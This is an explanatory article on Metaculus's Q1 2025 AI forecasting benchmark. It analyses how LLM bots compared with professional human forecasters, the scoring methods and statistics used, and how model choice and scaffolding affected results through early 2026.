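# Metaculus's Q1 2025 AI Benchmarking Results: LLM Bots Against Pro Forecasters

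## What did the tournament test, and how were bots and Pros compared?

Metaculus is an online platform where people put probabilities on future events, such as whether the price of oil will pass $140 a barrel by a given date, and receive scores once the outcome is clear. Since 2024 it has also run tournaments for bots, which are programs that use one or more large language models to research a question and submit a forecast without human help. In the first quarter of 2025, Metaculus compared the best of these bots with ten experienced human forecasters on the same questions. The humans were significantly more accurate, as Ben Wilson and John Bash reported that June in Metaculus's *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*. In spring 2026, however, Metaculus measured a gap between bots and humans that was too small to distinguish from zero.

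### Metaculus, its Pros and the benchmarking series

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus, according to its *FAQ*. Metaculus asks its users for probabilities, whereas people in a prediction market buy and sell shares in an outcome. It combines the probabilities into the Community Prediction, the median of all users' forecasts on a question, with more weight on recent ones. Metaculus announced in 2022 that it had become a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter.

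Metaculus also pays a small group of Pro Forecasters, or Pros, whom it recruits mainly from the top of its own leaderboards. A candidate needs at least 75 resolved questions across several subjects and at least a year of experience. The Pros are therefore much harder to beat than an average user. Candidates also need a history of clear written comments, because clients want the reasoning as well as the forecast. According to Metaculus' *Pro Forecasters* page, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was one such client and received monthly reports with the Pros' forecasts on respiratory disease.

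The AI Benchmarking Series began in July 2024. Metaculus planned four quarterly tournaments, each with $30,000 in prizes, to compare the best AI forecasting with the best human forecasting on real-world questions. The Q1 2025 tournament was the third.

### Why the questions had to be live

The easiest way to test a forecasting model is to ask it about events that have already happened, but the model may have seen the answers. Its training text may include reports of the events, or its search tool may find articles published later. Researchers call this data leakage, and it can make a model that merely recalls the news look like a good forecaster.

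In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, announced a bot that it called superhuman at forecasting, and critics disputed its methods. Metaculus responded in a methodology post in early autumn 2024, near the end of the first tournament in its series. It said the series would use only live questions, about events whose outcomes nobody yet knew, so no model could have memorised the answers. Each quarter would also have new questions, so that bot makers could not tune their programs to a fixed test. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench, a separate test that follows the same principle with a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions.

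Even on live questions, a bot can look up other people's forecasts. The rules of the first tournament allowed this because human forecasters can do it too. But a bot that only copied a good public forecast would score well without reasoning. Metaculus therefore favoured questions that did not appear on other sites, and it hid the human forecasts on its own site while the bots were forecasting.

### The two contests

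In the bot tournament, 34 bot makers competed for $30,000 in prizes. Metaculus also entered 11 baseline bots, which could not win prizes. These all used the same simple prompt, so that differences in their scores would mostly reflect the underlying models. The 45 bots faced 424 questions on geopolitics, economics, elections, sport, technology and other subjects. Metaculus annulled 15 of these and excluded them from all scores, as it does when a question turns out to be badly specified or one of its assumptions fails.

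Each weekday, Metaculus opened ten questions together at a random time and closed them an hour later. In the first tournament, bots had 24 hours to answer. In its January 2025 *AI Forecasting Benchmark* announcement, Metaculus said the random timing was meant to reinforce the rule against a "human in the loop", because someone who can't predict when questions will appear has little chance to submit a forecast by hand. Bot makers could improve their prompts or switch to a newer model during the quarter, but the baseline bots stayed the same.

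In a separate tournament, the Pros forecast on 100 of the 424 bot questions. Metaculus chose these by hand from each week's questions, aiming for varied themes and independent outcomes. The Pros had two days for each question, and their tournament stayed private until it ended, so bots could not copy their forecasts. Metaculus annulled two questions and had trouble matching two others to the bot versions, which left 96 for the comparison.

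The bots had one hour to forecast, while the Pros had two days. The shorter window probably did little to hurt the bots, because a program can usually finish its searches and model calls well within an hour. But the longer window could have helped the Pros wherever it ran past the bots' hour, because they could take in later news.

Numeric and multiple-choice questions were new in Q1 2025. Metaculus had previously turned numeric questions into yes-or-no ones, such as whether US GDP would be above 2%, to test the bots' reasoning rather than their handling of a complicated software interface.

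| Question type | What a forecaster submits | Share of the 424 bot questions | Number in the comparison with Pros | Method for combining a team's forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | A probability of Yes | 57% | 48 | Median |
| Multiple-choice | A probability for each option, adding up to 100% | 22% | 24 | Median for each option, rescaled to add up to 100% |
| Numeric | A probability distribution over a range of values | 21% | 20 | Average of the distributions |

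Wilson and Bash give counts for the comparison that add up to 92, not 96, and do not explain the difference.

### How the scoring works

Every score in the tournament is based on the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. On a binary or multiple-choice question, a forecaster who gave that outcome 100% scores 0. Any lower probability gives a negative score, which falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. On a numeric question, the log score uses the forecaster's probability density at the true value instead.

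The log score is a "proper" scoring rule, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. It penalizes overconfidence heavily. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not.

A **peer score** is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and those of the other participants on the same question, multiplied by 100. If three people give 80%, 65% and 50% to an event that then happens, their peer scores are +33.9, +2.7 and −36.6. Higher scores are better, and the scores on a question always add up to zero. This adjusts for difficulty, since a surprising outcome lowers everybody's log score but leaves the average peer score at zero.

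A **spot peer score** uses only the forecast standing at one moment, here when the question closed, while an ordinary peer score covers the whole time a question is open. A Pro who changed a forecast several times over the two days was scored only on the last version.

A **head-to-head score** is a spot peer score with only two participants, in this case the bot team and the Pro team. The formula is:

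100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

Both probabilities are the ones that the teams gave to what happened. A negative result means that the bots did worse.

On a binary question where the Pros say 80% and the bots say 65%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.65 ÷ 0.80), or about −20.8, if the event happens. If it does not happen, the score uses the probabilities they gave to that outcome, 35% for the bots and 20% for the Pros, so the bots score 100 × ln(0.35 ÷ 0.20), or about +56.0.

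If the true chance is 80%, the bots have an 80% chance of losing 20.8 points and a 20% chance of gaining 56.0, so their expected score is about −5.4. If the true chance is 65%, their expected score is about +6.1. The better forecast wins on average, but any single question gives the bots either −20.8 or +56.0, and the worse forecast sometimes wins by the larger margin. Detecting a difference of five or six points therefore requires averaging over many questions.

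A few bad misses can also swing an average. Metaculus limits binary forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which keeps the score on any one question between −691 and 691 points. In the first tournament, one of Metaculus's own bots gave a 1% chance to an outcome at a music awards show that the median bot put at 62%. The outcome occurred, and the bot's peer score on that question was −383.

### How Metaculus built the two teams

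The main comparison was between the combined forecasts of two teams, one made up of all ten Pros and the other of ten selected bots.

Combining forecasts protects a team from such errors. If nine bots give about 60% on a binary question and the tenth gives 1%, the median stays near 60%. On multiple-choice questions, the medians of the separate options rarely add up to 100%, so they have to be rescaled. Medians of 50%, 30% and 10% become 55.6%, 33.3% and 11.1%. For numeric questions, Metaculus averaged the ten distributions, so if only one bot gave any probability to the value that occurred, the team's forecast still gave it a tenth of that bot's probability.

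Metaculus ranked the 45 bots by their total spot peer score on the questions outside the 96 shared with the Pros (a little over 300 scored questions) and put the top ten on the team. Some of the 45 bots will do well on any set of questions by luck, so choosing the ten with the best results on the shared questions would have inflated the team's score. Luck could still help a bot onto the team, but it would not carry over to the questions used for the comparison. Metaculus likens this to a qualifying tournament, with the Pros having qualified through their earlier results.

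Ranking bots by total score favours good bots that entered early and ran reliably, because a bot gets 0 for every question it misses. An excellent bot that joined late could be left off the team. Earlier quarters used a different rule, which produced a "team" of just one bot in Metaculus' *Q4 AI Benchmarking* analysis.

### Question weights

Some questions overlap so much that they are almost the same question. In 2024, Metaculus asked separately whether each of 15 countries would confirm infections with a certain strain of mpox. If the virus spread, many of these questions would resolve Yes, and if it stayed contained, most would resolve No. One correct judgment about the spread could therefore count as many as 15 times.

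The methodology post proposed giving repeated or related questions a weight below 1. A repeated question counts for half the second time, a third the third time, and so on. In a group of N logically related questions, each has a weight of log₂(N + 1) ÷ (N + 1), so three questions count for 0.5 each, or 1.5 together, and a group of 64 counts for about six. For questions that were merely similar, Metaculus used its own judgement.

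In the first tournament, one of Metaculus's bots did badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms, and weighting moved it from 13th place to 6th on the provisional leaderboard. In Q1 2025, all the questions in the Pro comparison had a weight of 1, so weighting could affect which bots made the team but not the main result, the score between the two teams.

### What Metaculus fixed in advance

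Metaculus chose its scoring method in advance because, it said, an analyst who has seen the results can usually find some method that supports a preferred conclusion. In its 2024 post, it committed to using head-to-head scores on questions that both bots and Pros had answered, weighting the questions, and picking the bot team based on bot-only questions.

It also committed Metaculus to a single main comparison. Testing every bot separately against the Pros would make false positives more likely, because with enough bots, a few would seem to beat the Pros by chance. The post illustrates this with coins. If 100 fair coins are each tossed five times, about three will land heads every time, and anyone who looked only at those three would think they were biased.

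Metaculus used a weighted t-test, which estimates whether an average differs from zero by more than chance would explain. The test assumes that scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, but the actual scores had more extreme values than that. Metaculus therefore also tried bootstrapping, which draws many new samples from the observed scores and doesn't make this assumption. It had expected bootstrapping to give wider confidence intervals than the t-test, but the intervals were narrower, and Metaculus kept the t-test. For one bot, the 95% confidence interval was −14 to 28 with the t-test and −8 to 20 with bootstrapping.

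The post appeared when many results of the first tournament were already visible, so the commitment was only partial for that quarter. But it appeared months before the first Q1 2025 question. Wilson and Bash generally followed it, except that they used a simpler rule to select the bot team. Metaculus adopted that rule before it knew the results.

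## How large was the gap, and how strong is the evidence for it?

On the 96 shared questions, the bot team's average head-to-head score against the Pros was −17.7, with a 95% confidence interval of −28.3 to −7.0. The whole interval is below zero, so the Pros' lead is unlikely to be due to chance. About half of the bots' deficit came from multiple-choice questions, which made up a quarter of the total.

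### What a score of −17.7 means

The average head-to-head score of −17.7 corresponds to a probability ratio of e^(−0.177), or about 0.84, so the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 16% less probability than the Pros did. For example, if the Pros gave that outcome 60%, the bots would have given it about 50%. On numeric questions, the ratio is between probability densities.

The 16% comes from a geometric average, which multiplies the 96 ratios together and takes the 96th root. If the bots give half as much probability as the Pros on one question and twice as much on another, the two differences cancel out.

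Converting the confidence interval in the same way gives a range from 25% less probability to 7% less. The evidence that a gap existed is therefore much stronger than the evidence about its exact size.

### The bots on the team

Metaculus's selection rule produced a team of five baseline bots and five entries from outside bot makers:

- **Baseline bots:** metac-o1, metac-o1-preview, metac-perplexity, metac-Gemini-Exp-1206 and metac-claude-3-5-sonnet-latest
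- **Outside entries:** Pgodzinai, manticAI, GreeneiBot2, acm_bot and twsummerbot

The baseline bots are named after the models that made their forecasts, except metac-perplexity, which used Perplexity to search for news and OpenAI's o1 to forecast. Three of the ten bots therefore used o1 or its preview version. Five of the ten used the same prompt.

Combining forecasts works best when the forecasters make different mistakes, because the mistakes then partly cancel out. Bots with the same model and prompt probably share many mistakes, so the bot team may have gained less from combining than ten unrelated bots would have. Wilson and Bash did not test this.

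Ten was also an arbitrary size for the team. Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* for early 2026 compared teams of different sizes and found that teams of two to ten bots scored about the same against the Pros, while much larger teams did worse. Those bots were newer and better, but the finding suggests a slightly smaller team would not have changed the 2025 result much.

### Reconstructing the test

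The published interval is enough to reconstruct the t-test:

1. The interval extends about 10.65 points on either side of the average. With 96 questions, a 95% interval extends 1.985 standard errors each way, so the standard error was 10.65 ÷ 1.985, or about 5.4 points. This is roughly how much the average would vary if Metaculus repeated the comparison on new sets of 96 similar questions.
2. The standard error equals the spread of the individual scores (their standard deviation) divided by the square root of the number of questions. The spread was therefore about 5.4 × √96, or 53 points.
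3. Dividing the average by its standard error gives t = −17.7 ÷ 5.4, or about −3.3. The average was 3.3 standard errors below zero.

The two-sided p-value is 0.0014, meaning that if the two teams were equally accurate, a lead at least this large for either team would occur about once in 700 comparisons. The one-sided p-value, which covers only leads for the Pros, is 0.0007. Wilson and Bash round this one-sided value to 0.001 in their summary. Both p-values are far below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result is statistically significant either way.

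The standard deviation across questions was 53 points, three times the size of the gap. The bots gave the actual outcome about half as much probability as the Pros did on a question one standard deviation below the average, and about 40% more on a question one standard deviation above it. The bots must have beaten the Pros on a good number of individual questions, and the Pros' advantage only becomes clear over many questions.

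### Could the gap be due to chance?

The t-test relies on two assumptions that might not hold. One is that the scores follow a bell curve, which they did not quite do in this tournament or the first. Wilson and Bash describe the Q1 scores as roughly symmetric, with a slight lean towards bot losses and "fat tails" of extreme scores on both sides.

Fat tails make the p-value less exact, but they probably do not overturn the result. An average over 96 questions follows a bell curve much more closely than the individual scores do. Extreme scores also increase the standard error, which makes significance harder to reach.

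One very bad miss could not have produced the gap either. With a spread of 53 points, a single question can move the average by at most about 5 points. Even if one question had lowered it by that much, the bots would have averaged about −12 on the other 95.

The other assumption is that the questions were independent. Metaculus chose them with this in mind, but some of the 96 could still have depended on the same events, such as a US government decision. Assuming the same average and spread, the gap would lose significance at the 0.05 level only if the overlap made the 96 questions equivalent to about 36 independent ones. That much overlap is unlikely in a hand-picked set with varied themes.

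### The gap by question type

The bots did much worse on multiple-choice questions than on the other types. In the table below, each type's total is its average score multiplied by the number of questions of that type.

| Question type | Questions | Average score | Total points | Share of the deficit | Bots' probability for what happened, compared with the Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 48 | −9.8 | −470 | 28% | 9% less |
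| Multiple-choice | 24 | −37.5 | −900 | 53% | 31% less |
| Numeric | 20 | −8.7 | −174 | 10% | 8% less (density) |
| Missing from the breakdown | 4 | about −39 | about −155 | 9% | about 32% less |
| All | 96 | −17.7 | −1,699 | 100% | 16% less |

The figures for the four questions missing from Wilson and Bash's breakdown come from subtracting the three known totals from the overall total. Multiple-choice questions account for at least half of the deficit, whatever type these four were.

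These subsamples are small, and Wilson and Bash advise treating the differences between them as tentative. They give no confidence intervals for multiple-choice or numeric questions because there were too few scores to check the t-test's assumptions.

The overall result depends partly on the multiple-choice questions. By a rough calculation, the bots' average on the other 72 questions would be about −11. If those questions had the same 53-point spread as the full set, the standard error would be about 6.2 points. The average would then be 1.8 standard errors below zero, just short of the usual threshold for significance. With the same spread, the average for the 48 binary questions alone would be 1.3 standard errors below zero. The actual spread on these questions may have been smaller, which would make the evidence stronger.

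This does not undermine the main test, because Metaculus had committed in advance to a single comparison across all the shared questions. But the Q1 2025 result is much better evidence that the Pros were ahead on this mix of questions than that they were ahead on yes-or-no questions alone.

The bots' weakness on multiple-choice questions was probably not due to chance, because they also did worst on that type in the following quarter. The cause is less clear. Some of the deficit may come from faulty software rather than poor judgement, since bot makers had to write new code for multiple-choice and numeric questions.

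The bot tournament offers some support for this explanation. Metaculus' *Announcing the Winners of the Q1 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* ranks metac-o1 first across all question types but fifth on binary questions, behind manticAI, Pgodzinai, GreeneiBot2 and acm_bot. Those four outside entries therefore did worse against the baseline bot on the new question types than on binary ones.

In a survey after the tournament, one team said it had lost a lot of points because of bugs in its numeric forecasts. The next quarter, Metaculus found a bug in the code that many bots used to read a model's multiple-choice answers, and it relaunched eight affected questions. Metaculus did not report such a bug for Q1.

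However, software problems cannot be the full explanation. Numeric questions were just as new, and the bot team scored no worse on them than on binary questions. Averaging ten distributions may have kept errors by one or two bots from hurting the team's score.

### Comparisons with individual Pros and with the crowd

Metaculus also ranked the bots and Pros individually by total spot peer score on the 96 questions. Pros took the first ten places, and metac-o1 came 11th. Some bots might have placed as high as ninth in a ranking by average score, but they had answered fewer questions, so their averages were less certain. On the 48 binary questions alone, metac-perplexity came sixth.

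Wilson and Bash recommend giving these rankings little weight because they involve so many separate comparisons. That is a good reason to doubt that metac-perplexity was really better than several Pros on binary questions, but a weaker reason to doubt the overall ranking, where no bot reached the top ten despite many chances to do so by luck.

Metaculus also compared the bots with a much broader group, the 617 people who took part in its Quarterly Cup in the first quarter of 2025. The Cup is one of Metaculus's main tournaments and is open to both newcomers and experts. Metaculus copied 27 of the 42 Cup questions into the bot tournament, then combined the participants' latest forecasts, weighted equally, into a crowd forecast.

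For this comparison, Metaculus reselected the bot team using only questions outside the 27. One of the ten members changed, with cookics_bot_TEST replacing metac-claude-3-5-sonnet-latest. The crowd had three to seven days to forecast. Metaculus scored the forecasts as they stood just before it revealed the Community Prediction, so the bots could not copy it.

The crowd beat the bot team by 4.8 points, meaning the bots gave the outcomes about 5% less probability. Wilson and Bash did not calculate a confidence interval because the scores failed a test of whether they followed a bell curve. If the scores varied about as much as in the Pro comparison, the standard error would be about 10 points, twice the lead. The result is very weak evidence that the crowd was better than the bots. The crowd and the Pros answered different questions, so the result also can't be used to show that the crowd was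 weaker than the Pros.

### An outside comparison with expert forecasters

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 models on 464 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus's tournaments in the second half of 2024. The events had already happened, so to keep the models from seeing the outcomes, Lu used models whose training data ended before the questions opened and filtered the news articles they were given by date. Each model made five forecasts per question, and Lu compared the combined forecasts with those of ten experts paid by Metaculus.

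Lu used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Lu concluded that the experts were far ahead. They scored 0.0225, while OpenAI's o3, the best model on the main set of 334 questions, scored 0.1352.

However, the experts' 0.0225 is their median score across questions, while o3's 0.1352 is a mean, so the two numbers are not comparable. A forecaster's mean Brier score depends heavily on a minority of bad misses, which have little effect on the median. The experts' mean was 0.1573, slightly worse than o3's.

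That does not show that o3 was the better forecaster, because the experts answered only 157 of the 334 questions, and those may have been harder than the rest. On a second set of questions, from late 2024, the experts averaged 0.1222 on 41 questions and the best model, o3-pro, averaged 0.1307 on 130. This difference is much smaller than the experts' standard error of 0.031. Lu's data therefore neither confirm nor contradict the gap Metaculus found in Q1 2025.

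### Time, news and teamwork

The Pros and bots worked under different conditions. This affects how much of the gap in scores reflects better judgement by the Pros, but does not cast doubt on the gap itself.

The most serious possibility is that the Pros had later news than the bots. Wilson and Bash do not report when the bots' one hour occurred relative to the Pros' two days. The Pros could have used almost two days of additional news if the bots' hour came first, but the bots had the most recent information if it came last. In spring 2026, Metaculus had the bots forecast during the last 90 minutes of the Pros' three days, but it may have timed them differently a year earlier.

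Even if the Pros had later news, it probably mattered on only a few questions. For the 2024 tournament questions that Lu studied, the outcome came an average of 38 days after the forecast. If the Q1 2025 questions were similar, two more days of news would seldom have settled the answer. The extra news could still have helped a lot on questions that resolved within days, and a few large wins can noticeably change the average.

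The Pros could also spend more time on research. A person with two days can follow up an odd detail, check the question's wording and reconsider the forecast. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the Pros' greater effort on each question.

The Pros also worked as a group. Metaculus says that in Q2 2025 they could see each other's forecasts and discuss each question in the comments. Wilson and Bash do not describe these arrangements for Q1, but mention that the Pros had practised as a team. If one Pro found an important article or noticed a tricky detail in the wording, the others could revise their forecasts before the question closed. The bots worked separately, and Metaculus combined their forecasts only afterwards.

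Collaboration makes the individual rankings less informative. If the Pros learned from each other, their ten high places are not independent evidence of human skill, and a Pro working alone might have ranked lower. The Pros could also use AI tools to speed up their research. When Metaculus asked some of them about their progress after the Q2 tournament, they said teamwork and borrowing each other's forecasting patterns had helped more than those tools.

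Some of the gap came from the bots' poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. In Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a statistical correction for over- and underconfidence improved the bots' Brier scores from Q1 and Q2 2025 by 0.016 on binary questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Both improvements were statistically significant but small, so simple miscalibration seems unlikely to explain most of the large multiple-choice deficit. However, Brier scores penalize extreme misses less than the log scores used in the main comparison.

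In spring 2026, the Pros still had more time than the bots and could still read each other's forecasts, but their lead over these better bots was only 1.25 points. The weaknesses of the earlier bots therefore probably explain much of the gap in Q1 2025.

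## How did Metaculus's own baseline bots do, and what did they show?

The best of the 45 bots in the Q1 2025 tournament was metac-o1, a baseline bot that ran Metaculus's short standard prompt on OpenAI's o1 model. It beat the entries from all 34 outside bot makers. Wilson and Bash concluded that the choice of model mattered more than scaffolding, meaning the search tools, prompts and repeated runs that developers build around a model. Their conclusion fits most entries in this tournament, but one outside bot gained a great deal from scaffolding, and by late 2025 the best outside bots were well ahead of the baseline bots.

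### How a baseline bot worked

Each baseline bot first searched for recent news about the question. Nine of the eleven used AskNews, a news search service. The bot then put the results into a prompt with the question's title, background, resolution criteria and fine print, and the current date. The prompt described the model as a professional forecaster in a job interview and the news as a report from a research assistant.

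On a yes-or-no question, the model had to write down four things before giving a forecast:

1. How much time was left until the outcome would be known
2. What the outcome would be if nothing changed
3. A short scenario that would lead to No
4. A short scenario that would lead to Yes

The prompt also included a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. The model finished with a probability between 0% and 100%.

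In the Quarterly Cup, metac-o1 made five forecasts each time and submitted a combination of them. Metaculus said its baseline bots normally did five runs in the next quarter. It is less clear whether metac-o1 did so in the Q1 bot tournament. In a survey that Metaculus ran after Q2, one bot maker described the winning o1 entry as a single run.

Metaculus gave competitors the same code as a template. Anyone willing to pay for o1 could therefore have entered a nearly identical bot.

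### First place for metac-o1

On Metaculus's final leaderboard, metac-o1 scored 3,631 points. The best outside entry, manticAI, came third with 2,055 points and won the largest prize, $7,685. The next largest prizes went to acm_bot ($5,499) and GreeneiBot2 ($4,065).

Metac-o1's lead over manticAI averaged about 4 points per question across the 409 scored questions. Wilson and Bash give a margin of error of about 4 points either way for the average score of another baseline bot, metac-gpt-4o. If metac-o1's average was about as uncertain, luck could explain its lead.

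The other baseline bots also did well as a group. Ten of the top 17 bots won prizes, and the other seven, in 1st, 2nd, 4th, 6th, 13th, 15th and 16th place, were probably all baseline bots, which could not win prizes. However, the baseline bot metac-gpt-4o came second to last, in 44th place. It used the same prompt and news service as metac-o1, which came first, so the difference between them came almost entirely from the model. Wilson and Bash note that models that ranked high on general AI leaderboards also tended to forecast better.

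ManticAI, a startup with five people at the time, had a bot that drew on news, Wikipedia, economic and financial data, and other people's forecasts. The bot also used standard forecasting techniques such as base rates (how often similar events happened in the past). Its final forecast came from o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model that ManticAI chose because it did well in internal tests and was fast and fairly cheap.

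Cost also influenced the other competitors, most of whom used cheaper models than o1. Metac-o1's victory was therefore mainly a win for a strong model with little scaffolding over weaker models with more of it. Hardly anyone tested how much good scaffolding could improve o1, so the tournament did not show the best forecasting that the models of early 2025 could have produced.

Four outside bots beat metac-o1 on binary questions. Developers had already spent two quarters refining their bots for yes-or-no questions, and at least one of the four, manticAI, used a cheaper model. With enough development, scaffolding could apparently make up for some of the difference between models.

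### The baseline bots in the Quarterly Cup

Metaculus also entered two baseline bots in its Quarterly Cup as ordinary participants. They could update their forecasts while a question was open, and Metaculus scored them over that whole period instead of at a single moment. Among 617 participants, metac-o1 came 25th with 307 points and metac-gpt-4o came 547th with −119. The Community Prediction scored 1,189, which would have earned third place.

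This put metac-o1 in the top 5%, but Wilson and Bash warn that this doesn't mean it forecast better than 95% of the participants on a typical question. Points add up over the Cup's 42 questions, so participants gain by answering every question and updating often. A bot can easily do both, while some human participants answered only one question.

Later Cups support this explanation. Metaculus (2026) compared its baseline bots with people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions:

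| Cup | Baseline bot's model | Rank among all participants | Rank among frequent participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

Each bot ranked in the top 7% overall but in the lower half of frequent participants. Everyone who beat the bots was a frequent participant. Metaculus did not publish the same comparison for Q1 2025, but participation probably contributed a lot to metac-o1's rank as well.

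Luck also played a part, because with only 42 questions, one good forecast can move a participant several places. In *What will the highest rank of metac-GPT4o or metac-o1 be* (2025), a Cup question by the Metaculus user skmmcj, the community forecast was 121st place. The question resolved at 34th, metac-o1's rank at the time. Metac-o1's forecast had been much better than the community's, and the points from this question lifted the bot from 34th to 25th.

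Wilson and Bash see the community's low expectations as another hint that metac-o1 was lucky, since the Community Prediction is usually reliable. The Pros expected even less. According to Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, they gave a 0.7% chance that a Metaculus bot would reach the Cup's top 100, while the bots gave 81%. The Pros had looked up the two bots' current ranks, 277th and 299th, and expected little change. The bots failed to find the ranks and relied on the general trend of AI progress, but they were right despite doing worse research than the Pros.

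### Did the model matter more than the scaffolding?

The clearest evidence that scaffolding helped in Q1 2025 is twsummerbot, built by one hobbyist with professional software experience. It used only GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, yet came eighth, while metac-gpt-4o came 44th with the standard prompt. Its maker put between two weeks and a month of full-time work into it. The bot could choose when to use its research tools, and it made 50 to 100 model calls per question.

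On average, twsummerbot scored 5.51 points per question (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 10.61), and metac-gpt-4o scored −5.53 (−9.60 to −1.46). The 11-point difference means that twsummerbot typically gave the actual outcome about 1.12 times the probability that metac-gpt-4o did. It answered only 263 of the 409 questions, which lowered its rank. With the same average on all of them, twsummerbot would have come third.

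Luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The intervals give a difference of about 3.3 standard errors, which would occur by chance about once in a thousand comparisons. Wilson and Bash singled out twsummerbot because it stood out from the other prize winners, which makes a fluke more likely, but even after allowing for ten such comparisons, the probability is only about 1%.

Replacing GPT-4o with o1 in the standard bot raised the average score by about 14 points, from −5.5 to roughly 9. Building twsummerbot's scaffolding around GPT-4o raised it by 11 points. The two effects were about the same size, although o1 was the best of the baseline models and twsummerbot's scaffolding was unusually successful.

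Most prize winners gained much less from their scaffolding. Some scored only slightly higher than the baseline bot with the same model, and others combined several models, so they are hard to compare directly. For a typical bot maker in early 2025, switching to o1 would probably have helped more than further work on scaffolding. Wilson and Bash's conclusion holds in that sense, but twsummerbot is good evidence that well-made scaffolding could help a lot.

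### What the bot makers reported

Metaculus surveyed the bot makers after the tournament and received 11 responses, ten of them from prize winners. That is too few to show which methods work. Bot makers who spent more time on their bots tended to rank lower. The correlation between hours and rank number was 0.43, but with 11 responses it would have to exceed about 0.6 to be statistically significant. The link between the number of model calls and rank was even weaker.

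All ten prize winners took a median or average of several forecasts. This may well have helped them, but only one bot maker who didn't win a prize answered the survey, so it can't show whether less successful bots did the same.

The written comments are more useful as a record of what developers thought they had learned. Several believed the newest models were making their own work unnecessary. One was leaving the competition after nine months, having concluded that a one-line prompt to a leading model beat the system they had built. Others thought accurate research was now the best way to improve a bot, since one false or invented detail could spoil a forecast. One developer blamed technical faults that made their bot miss many questions.

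### Scaffolding in later seasons

In Q2 2025, the baseline bots were still close to the top. The bot metac-o3, which used OpenAI's newer o3 model, came second of 96 with 5,131 points. The winner, built by a developer called Panshul42, scored 5,899. It wrote separate research reports on historical rates and on the details of the case, then combined five forecasts from three kinds of model. The two bots' confidence intervals overlapped considerably, so the winner's more elaborate system was not clearly better than the standard prompt.

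The best plain baseline bot then fell to 14th in Fall 2025 and 18th in Spring 2026:

| Season | Place of the best plain baseline bot | Place as a share of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 4th of 55 | 7% |
| Q4 2024 | 6th of 44 | 14% |
| Q1 2025 | 1st of 45 | 2% |
| Q2 2025 | 2nd of 96 | 2% |
| Fall 2025 | 14th of 134 | 10% |
| Spring 2026 | 18th of 173 | 10% |

These ranks make the decline look larger than it was, because the number of bots grew. Relative to the size of the field, the baseline bots ranked no worse in 2026 than in late 2024. Their first and second places in early 2025 were the exception, and came when few competitors were paying for the best models.

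Comparing bots that use the same model gives better evidence. Metaculus reports that in Fall 2025, the five best scaffolded bots using GPT-5 beat the GPT-5 baseline bot by 5 to 11 points per question. The baseline bots were improving by about 0.9 points a month as new models came out, so Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding was worth about nine months of model progress. That estimate is probably somewhat too high for scaffolding in general, because the five bots were selected for their success, some of which may have been luck.

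By then, 34 of 39 bot makers who answered a survey were using a frontier model, one of the most capable available. When competitors all use similar models, the choice of model explains little of the difference in their results, and scaffolding explains more. In Q1 2025, by contrast, the bots' models ranged from GPT-4o to o1. The conclusion that models mattered more than scaffolding depended on that range, so it does not always hold for AI forecasting.

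Newer models may again have given outside bots some of their lead in Spring 2026. Metaculus reports that nine of the ten best-placed outside bot makers who answered that season's survey used GPT-5.4. The best baseline bot used the older GPT-5.1, and Metaculus did not change its bots during the season. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* analyzed about 42 bots from that season and found that, among 33 features, using GPT-5.4 had the strongest correlation with a bot's score. None of the correlations was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

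Prompt wording is only one part of scaffolding, and the evidence that it matters is mixed. Metaculus searched automatically for a better GPT-4.1 prompt, judging each version by how closely its forecasts matched the Community Prediction. The new prompt beat the standard one in that test but did worse on live questions in Fall 2025, averaging 2.8 points to the standard prompt's 4.7. In Spring 2026, however, a GPT-4.1 bot with an optimized prompt came seventh among Metaculus's 65 bots, ahead of bots running several newer models.

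### Did the choice of search provider matter?

Wilson and Bash also reported that AskNews was better than other search providers, though the differences in score were not statistically significant. They based this on three baseline bots that all used o1 to forecast. The highest scorer, metac-o1, got its news from AskNews, while metac-perplexity used Perplexity's Sonar Pro and metac-exa used the search engine Exa. For the Exa bot, GPT-4o chose the search terms and filters and summarized the most relevant passages.

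The advantage did not last. In Q2 2025, Metaculus tested different providers with two models. AskNews came first with Gemini 2.5 Pro but only third with DeepSeek-R1, behind two versions of Perplexity. Across Q1, Q2 and Fall 2025, Metaculus found that no provider had a significant or consistent lead.

In Spring 2026, Metaculus ran eleven bots that used DeepSeek-R1 with different search arrangements. The bot using Perplexity's Sonar Pro averaged 3.5 points per question and the one using AskNews averaged 3.2, but both confidence intervals included zero. The AskNews bot scored higher than a bot that did no research, but their confidence intervals overlapped.

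Using several research providers may help more than finding the best one. In the Fall 2025 survey, bots with more research sources tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.42. Prize winners used an average of 1.75 sources, while the other bot makers used 1. But developers who pay for extra sources may also put more work into the rest of their bots, and that could explain the higher scores instead.

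## Did the gap change from quarter to quarter, and where does it stand now?

The Pros have beaten the bot team in all six of Metaculus's comparisons. Their lead showed no reliable change over the first four, from mid-2024 to mid-2025, but by early 2026 it had almost disappeared.

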